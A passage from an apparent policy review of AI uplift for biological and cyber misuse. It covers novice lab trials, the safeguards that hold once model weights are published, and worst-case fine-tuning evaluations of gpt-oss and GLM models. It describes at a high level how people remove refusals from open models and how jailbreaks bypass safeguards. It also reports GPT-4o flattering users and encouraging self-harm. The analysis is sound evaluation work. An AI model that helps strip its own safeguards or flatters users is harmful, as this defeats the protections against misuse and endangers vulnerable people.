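The chance of an error-free protocol can also rise faster than the average number of errors falls. Suppose, for illustration, that a writer has the same chance of getting each of the 18 critical points right, and that the points are independent. If the average is 6.6 failures, about one protocol in 3,700 will have none. At 4.3 failures, about one in 140 will have none, and at 1.8, about one in seven. A model that cut the average from 6.6 to 4.3, or by about a third, would therefore make an error-free protocol about 27 times as likely.

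Real errors aren't independent, and some points are much harder than others. If every writer fails on the same two points, no protocol will work, however much the others improve. But graders saw only the finished documents, whereas an attacker could go back to the model after each failure and might correct the mistake on a later attempt. How much that helps depends on whether the attacker can tell what went wrong in the lab, which grading a written plan can't test.

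## Uplift in the laboratory

Most of the public evidence on whether a model helps novices with practical laboratory work comes from two studies, the small Los Alamos pilot and Active Site's trial with 153 people. The gains they found in the laboratory were smaller and less certain than those on written tests. Researchers disagree about why and about whether better models will close the gap.

### Tacit knowledge

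Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. In a laboratory, it includes knowing how to move tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep samples free of contamination and notice when cells look unhealthy. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich von Hayek and to Michael Polanyi. Hayek wrote in 1945 about local knowledge that buyers and sellers act on but can't fully express. Polanyi argued in 1966 that science relies on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods.

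A language model learns mainly from text, so it may miss what scientists don't write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill depends on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from mentors. If that is right, a model could outscore virologists on an exam and still leave a novice unable to do an experiment.

A model could supply some types of tacit knowledge more easily than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 SecureBio article by Jia, Bostock and Mak, describes three types. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually doesn't, and a model may have learned a lot of it from troubleshooting guides and forum posts. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like a steady hand. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know only part of it.

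### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an experiment with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a lab bench. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the gap appeared on the second day, when three of the four people still working without the model failed. The result is consistent with uplift, but if the model had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

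In early sessions, volunteers found spoken and video instructions distracting and went back to text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to prefer audio and video. The earlier model repeatedly described a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. An expert grading a written protocol might reward that thoroughness even though it can hinder someone in the middle of an experiment.

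### Active Site's trial

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Active Site, in which novices, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but staff gave no technical help.

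The control group had ordinary internet resources, including YouTube. The other group also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers off, and sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The table combines the paper's figures with the rounded ones in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

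| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Production of a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, including the one for the core sequence (risk ratio 0.79). The difference in cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

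Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without. The difference was significant (P = 0.025), but it deserves less weight than the result for all 153 participants because it excludes dropouts and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

Few people completed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they planned only after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. These figures make a modest benefit more likely than none, and a threefold one unlikely.

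Finally, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with models did better on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly, which is why fewer people in the group with models completed that task.

### How the results fit together

People with models got further at almost every step, but slightly fewer of them completed the core sequence. Both can be true because the core result is based on only nine successes, while the cell culture result is based on 95.

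Those nine successes were also more than would be expected from the success rates on the individual tasks. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at the two had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. The same few able or careful people probably tended to succeed at everything, in which case the main result depended heavily on how many of them happened to be in each group.

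The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the four before it. An early lead therefore carries through to later steps even if the model gives no further help. Much of the benefit may have come at the start, when participants had to find an approach and work out what they needed. In DNA assembly, for example, people with models requested materials sooner than the control group but were about as likely to request the right ones.

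The pooled estimate differs from the core result because it also uses data from the other tasks. When Hong and colleagues used the same statistical model to estimate the effect on the core sequence, the risk ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), even though no more participants had succeeded. It rose because the statistical model assumes that AI has related effects on different tasks, and participants with AI did slightly better on most of the other tasks. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since an AI model could help with growing cells and hinder DNA assembly. A true risk ratio of about 1.3 would be compatible with the core result, the cell culture result and the pooled estimate, but the trial was too small to establish it.

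Participants with and without AI models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This comparison puts AI at a slight disadvantage, because participants with models divided their use among three companies' products. But a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like, which is hard to convey in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so hard work alone probably doesn't explain the disappointment among people with models.

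The trial found much less uplift than Zhang and colleagues did on written tasks, where a model raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold. It also provided what METR (2026) calls a baseline for novice ability, which experts had disagreed about. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to keep cells alive and growing. Scientists usually learn this from a mentor, so many had expected tacit knowledge to make it difficult.

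The baseline applies to separate tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, some of them simpler than the real work. The trial was harder than real life in other ways, because participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

At first, most failures in DNA assembly seemed to happen at the bench, which suggested a lack of practical skill. According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for the task, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded.

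Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, found a different explanation when they read the participants' laboratory notebooks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA fit together and which method would join them. Many people in the original count of 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis, published in November 2026, therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

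| Stage | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In their last attempt, 31 people followed a plan that could not have worked, however good their lab technique. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The success rate at the bench was only 21% (12 of 56) by the original count.

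The models' wrong advice contributed to the bad plans. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials. This makes the result less reassuring, because the next version of a chatbot might correct such errors, though it may not help much if novices fail because they lack hands-on practice.

But the reanalysis doesn't show that practical skill was unimportant. Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as 41%". People who chose the right pieces may have been more careful than the others, so the others might have failed at the bench even with a correct plan.

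As a rough calculation, suppose better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would have completed DNA assembly, or 32%, compared with 18% of the control group. Models would then have nearly doubled the success rate for this task instead of slightly lowering it. The effect on the core sequence would still have been limited unless the models had also given better help with virus production, where only 14 people in the group succeeded.

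According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The newer models recommend the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and they handle badly written questions much better, which could be especially important for novices. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

Only a new trial can show whether it would, because someone who got past the puzzle might get stuck at a later step that few participants reached in 2025. These counts also cover only the group with models. The control group faced the same puzzle, and 14 of its 76 members completed the task. Without knowing how many of the others chose the wrong pieces, it is hard to say how many of the bad plans the models caused and how many resulted from the difficulty of the puzzle.

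### Whether practical skill will remain a barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that written information has never been enough to make a biological weapon. One of her examples is a Soviet weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The factory's staff had detailed protocols and samples but took five years to succeed. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and then needed another three years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

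If professionals with all the documents needed that much help, a novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to do better. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that novices can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct instructions don't teach the skill needed to follow them. To avoid detection, secret programmes also tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning. She wants researchers to assess a technology's effect on the whole process of making a weapon, not just on one stage.

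The Soviet case is good evidence that procedures don't transfer easily between laboratories. It tells us less about how long a small group would take, because a military factory has to produce far more than such a group would. The factory's staff also couldn't ask a document follow-up questions about a particular failure, as a user can with a model. This makes a model a little more like the visiting scientists, although it can't see the work unless the user shows it. An open model on a private computer could also give advice without the user revealing the project to anyone, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle to learning.

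Jia and colleagues argue that the idea of a single "tacit knowledge barrier" groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn, based on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time | Weeks to months |
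| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, but believe the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

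Most of those students had teachers, so the figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills, not that they can do so alone. Active Site's cell culture result is better evidence that people can learn alone, although very few participants completed the core sequence. The claim about the simplest route is harder for outsiders to check, because publishing the evidence could be dangerous. If the claim is wrong and even that route requires adapting procedures or diagnosing unfamiliar failures, the ease of learning basic techniques matters much less.

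According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, RAND researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in 2025 that analysts should stop presuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They broke tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities that a model might be able to explain. Their main example was Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training but built a bomb by learning from the internet and working through unexpected problems. They said his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

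Breivik's case shows that persistence can sometimes make up for a lack of training. But building a bomb is different from working with a living organism, and one success is little evidence of how many similar people tried and failed. Breivik also built his bomb without a chatbot. If determined people can already learn what they need from the internet, the skill barrier is lower than many assumed, but a model may also add little.

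There is some evidence that models can put experts' unspoken judgement into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this in teaching, with 456 people recruited online. Some received guidance that a model had drawn from expert teachers' work, some received the experts' own best explanation, and others received no guidance. The model's guidance worked better than the experts' explanation. This supports Brent and McKelvey's argument about weak tacit knowledge, but it tells us little about somatic knowledge, because the participants were writing replies to students, not learning a manual skill.

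Models still seem to have trouble deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next step. The two best of the five agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The test is harsh because it compares the agents' choices with the laboratory's, and other choices might have been reasonable. Its 20 tasks also come from drug discovery and genomics, where the next step may be less obvious than in a well-documented procedure.

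A one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had not used it. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. So better models may quickly stop giving the wrong advice that spoiled the DNA assembly task, but novices could still struggle when an experiment goes wrong in an unfamiliar way.

### Newer models and experienced users

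No public laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift from 2026 models, or uplift among people with laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on the user's expertise.

Experienced people might gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies but did little for the novices in theirs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks AI may help experts diagnose problems, although they would still need to test its suggestions in the lab. But experts have less to learn, and there are far fewer of them.

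Ordinary research offers only suggestive evidence about uplift in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. This showed that a model can learn from experimental results, but it did not measure how much more a person could do with the model's help.

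Real laboratory results are often messier and more ambiguous than the ones in test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, partly because older tests use images selected for scientific papers and may miss this ambiguity. A model that handled messy results better would be more useful to someone who can photograph a failed experiment but can't interpret it, though that person would still have to repeat the experiment correctly.

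A novice could also avoid the manual work by designing an experiment with AI and having trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. This would largely remove the practical obstacles that Active Site's participants faced. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that nobody has properly tested it. Some laboratory work is already being automated. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. An attacker who relied on an outside laboratory would need less skill, but would have to get the work past people who might ask what it was for.

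## What publishing the weights changes

Most of the trials described so far tested closed models. If a trial had shown alarming uplift, the developer could have tightened the model's filters within days or switched it off, but a decision to publish the weights is much harder to correct.

### Which safeguards survive a download

The table compares a model on its developer's own service with a private copy, which somebody runs on their own or rented computers.

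| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of misuse | Only the owner sees the conversations |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Safety classifier | Checks requests and answers | Works only if the owner chooses to run it |
| Later fixes | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who install the new version |
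| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Makes new copies harder to find, but old ones still work |
| Refusal training | Stays in place, though some prompts get round it | The owner can remove it |
| Knowledge the model never learned | Stays missing | Stays missing unless somebody adds it |

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's monitoring at least flagged the account. If the shooter had used a private copy of a model, no company would have received an alert or had to decide whether to contact the police.

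Closed models also have weaknesses. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", or all-purpose ways round the safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Because these models are closed, both companies can block the jailbreaks for everyone once they know about them.

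*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

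A developer can publish a safety classifier for others to run alongside an open model. The French company Mistral, for example, has released a small open one called Shieldstral. A school would have good reason to use it, because it could keep harmful material away from pupils, but an attacker would leave it off.

Licences have a similar weakness. Some forbid harmful uses, but these terms can be hard to enforce, according to a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy. A developer who can't see how people use a model will rarely find out that someone has broken the terms.

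Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Some of those people share the altered models, so a novice can use one without knowing how to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is the safeguard most likely to last after its weights are published, because people who download the model have nothing to unlock. Developers try to do this by filtering the training data, with mixed results so far.

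Many people use open models through a hosting company, often because the largest models need expensive data-centre chips. The hosting company can keep records, add filters and ban customers, and these safeguards will catch some careless users. But anyone can rent the same chips and run the model themselves, and the company that rents out the chips doesn't normally read the output of its customers' models.

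### What schools and researchers gain

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists the main benefits of open models: people can run them privately, adapt them, save money, and build on a version that no provider can change or shut down. Each could matter a lot to a school.

Pupils tell a tutor things that a school should keep private, such as what they find difficult and sometimes what is happening at home. If the school runs an open model on its own computers, none of this has to go to a company. Whether the school saves money is less certain. The weights are usually free, but the school needs suitable computers and somebody to maintain them, which a poor school may not have. A poor school might do better with a hosting company, which can be cheap because several companies can offer the same open model and have to compete on price. The school would then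 give up some of the privacy.

Adapting an open model could help most where commercial products serve people badly. For example, a university could train one further on its own country's medical guidelines. Teachers can also write instructions for a closed model, as they did for the tutors in Turkey and at Harvard, but they can't change the model itself unless its developer allows it.

People can also plan around a fixed version. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on BioTIER's questions between May and July 2026, so a virology course that relied on it in May might no longer have gotten answers in July. With an open model, the teacher decides when to change versions, but the model's mistakes remain until somebody installs a better one.

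Schools would probably lose little quality by choosing an open model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open models only four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, and a gap of a few months is unlikely to matter for school mathematics. But most of the learning trials used closed models, so there is little direct evidence of how well pupils learn with open ones.

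Some research is possible only with access to a model's weights. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, let independent researchers study safety on a model close to the best available. These researchers could examine and alter the model without asking its developer.

Open models can also help people whom a closed model wrongly refuses. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one to defend itself against an attack because a commercial model had refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both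 could be right, since Hugging Face has far more skilled engineers than most hospitals.

These benefits are hard to separate from the risks. Running a model privately protects an attacker's plan as well as a pupil's essay, and people who are free to adapt a model can also remove its refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends openness where people can manage the risks responsibly, and public investment in the ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse.

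### Why a test of the released version understates the risk

The amount of dangerous help people can get from a model depends on how often it answers and how good its answers are:

share of requests that get useful help = share answered × share of those answers that are useful

Suppose a model could give useful answers to 60 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 95% of the questions, whether or not it could answer them. A test of the released version would find about three useful answers. That is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user would get from a closed model. For an open model, 60 is the more important number, because someone could remove the refusals and get all 60 answers.

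Two evaluations of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, illustrate the limits of refusal tests. For the first, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack without an openly malicious purpose.

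CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. Well-known tricks for getting round refusals didn't help much, and often made its answers less detailed. That would be moderately reassuring about a closed model, but CAISI describes the GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because the tests used only prompts and left the refusal training in place.

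In the second evaluation, by SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch. This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious cyber requests. The difference is probably due to wording. CAISI deliberately made the purpose of its 30 requests obvious, and GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a stated bad purpose than to the task itself. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

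Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Such refusals in a closed model will also hinder most attackers. But if an open model refused this way, an attacker could train the refusals out and discover capabilities that the evaluators had been unable to measure.

Anthropic's test of the next version, GLM-5.3, has the same limitation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a rival developer that sells closed models, so it benefits from this comparison. Stronger refusals would have made GLM-5.3 less useful to casual attackers and to customers of hosting companies, but not to a capable attacker with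 a private copy.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Evaluators can estimate the real risk more accurately by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might and then testing it. This method is called worst-case fine-tuning, or malicious fine-tuning in OpenAI's terminology. OpenAI did this before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

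OpenAI's researchers altered the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make a version that almost never refused and further versions meant to be as capable as possible in biology or cyber security. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

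Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so if the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below it too. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

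The table shows how the version altered for biology did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, in multiple-choice questions | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
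| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

The test with long written answers shows why the model had to be altered. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%, so the zero did not reflect a lack of knowledge. On ProtocolQA, though, the altered version still did worse than the experts, even with training aimed at this weakness.

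Whether the altered model "underperforms" o3, as the abstract says, depends on the test. On four tests from SecureBio, including the Virology Capabilities Test, the two did about equally well on average. The altered model also scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that comparison.

In cyber security, the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on five simulated computer networks and on puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level puzzles, the altered model's improvement was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss outscored o3. No model, including o3, solved any of the simulated networks without hints. The tests had no human control group, but Wallace and colleagues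 expected that a professional could solve all the networks and most of the puzzles.

Removing refusals couldn't help on these tests, because the released model had never refused them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Repeated attempts could make up for some of these weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

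Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without advancing them much. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, along with considerations such as possible threats and available safeguards. Because OpenAI could do so little after the release, they gave more weight than in its earlier releases to marginal risk, meaning what the model would add to existing risks.

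### How much the gpt-oss study can support

OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose most of the tests, the comparison models and the threshold. SecureBio's tests and comments from outside groups such as METR provided some independent checking. Other researchers can now repeat the work on the published weights, but if they found that OpenAI was wrong, it would be too late to withdraw the model.

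The comparison with other open models was probably unfavourable to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to retrain the other models in the same way. A retrained Kimi K2 might have scored higher, so the study may exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

The study is less reliable as an estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple, and they didn't try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Somebody could also improve the same weights in 2028 with methods unknown in 2025, so even a thorough worst-case test can go out of date.

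OpenAI defines its High threshold in terms of help to novices, but the study tested only what models could do by themselves. In SecureBio and Scale AI's trial, novices scored much higher on biology questions when they had access to a set of models that included o3. A model roughly level with o3 could therefore give novices substantial help with written tasks. This doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work, where Active Site's trial of leading models from the same period found no significant effect.

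Most importantly, other models have since overtaken those in the study. The open model GLM-5.2 has scored well above o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, though the two models took different versions of the test. In July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had also begun treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in biology.

A developer that repeated the comparison today could therefore publish a model far more capable than gpt-oss and still truthfully report that it added little. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, and Wallace and colleagues say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

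### How often developers do this, and when

Few developers test open models in ways that suit the risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper from May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed four evaluation approaches designed for open models and reviewed 37 open model families released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they never published, but a school or government choosing a model can't take those into account.

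Cost may be part of the reason. OpenAI already had the computing power, the specialists and a set of difficult biology tests, and a small company or university might have none of these. A government institute could do the work for such developers if it received the weights before the public did.

The tests also have to come before publication. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend research on staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later. Some developers already leave a gap between release and publication. Moonshot AI, for example, made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation of the model's hacking abilities, but eleven days leaves very little time to investigate and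 fix a problem.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners took part in the testing during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no restrictions on use. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

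Two weeks is enough to run benchmarks and perhaps to warn the makers of vulnerable software, but too short for a human trial like Active Site's, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong refusals either, judging by Anthropic's results in September. It probably helped mainly by giving defenders a head start, which would help less in biology because a society can't develop and distribute a vaccine in two weeks.

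Developers decide for themselves whether to wait. The US government set up a voluntary safety review for AI models in 2026, but little is public about how it works. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the review apparently leaves out open models, both Chinese and American. If so, it omits the models for which review before release matters most, since developers of closed models can still respond to a bad result afterward.

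## When the model carries out the task itself: cyber tests

The biology trials measured how well people did a task when they could consult a model. In cyber security, a person can hand the whole task to the model. An AI agent with the right software can explore a network, choose and try a move, read the result and carry on for hours. All of this happens on computers, so there is no laboratory work, which is where many of Active Site's novices got stuck.

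### Uplift when the user does very little

Few novices could break into a company's network with only the internet to help them, so their success rate without a model is close to zero. If an agent needs only a goal from its user, the uplift for a novice is roughly the agent's own success rate. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of ten raises a novice's success rate by about 30 percentage points. The success rate of a professional who already succeeds eight times out of ten rises much less, but the agent may save them days of work.

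For such tasks, the most useful measurement is how well the model does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring this only as an extra condition in human trials. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made. An organisation that only partly cleans up after one intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper.

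OpenAI's safety thresholds reflect the same change. Its High threshold in biology is about meaningful help to novices, but its Critical threshold in cyber security doesn't refer to a user's skill. A model reaches that threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal.

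Price also matters more, because someone whose agent fails can simply start it again:

average cost of a success = average cost of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

If an agent costs $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in five, each success costs about $250 on average. A cheap model that almost never succeeds can therefore cost more per success than an expensive one that usually succeeds.

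The user still has to choose a target, set up the agent and avoid getting caught afterwards. In many tests the agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Specialists run these tests, so a beginner might get worse results from the same model.

### Why teachers and defenders need the same abilities

Security students learn partly by breaking into practice systems. A model that can do the exercise can also explain where a student went wrong. Defenders need this ability too, as Hugging Face did when it was attacked. A company with a thousand known flaws has to decide which to fix first, and the surest way to find out whether an intruder could use a flaw is to try exploiting it.

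Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI is already speeding up the repair of software flaws. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, he says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. A model that was bad at finding flaws would be less dangerous in an attacker's hands, but it would also be useless for these repairs.

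### Short tasks and a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two main kinds of cyber test. One is a short task in which a model has to solve a single self-contained problem. AISI rates the difficulty of each short task by how much experience a person would typically need to solve it.

| Grade | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
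| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

These 70 tasks come from a set of 96. UK AISI limited its July 2026 comparison to them so that it could include results from older models. It gave each model five attempts at each task.

Short tasks can show which skills a model has, but not whether it can combine them over a long job. They may also be getting too easy. RAND's results suggest that the best models will soon solve nearly all the puzzles used in hacking competitions, after which the scores will no longer distinguish between those models.

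The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that checkpoints also help researchers see where agents get stuck. But TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

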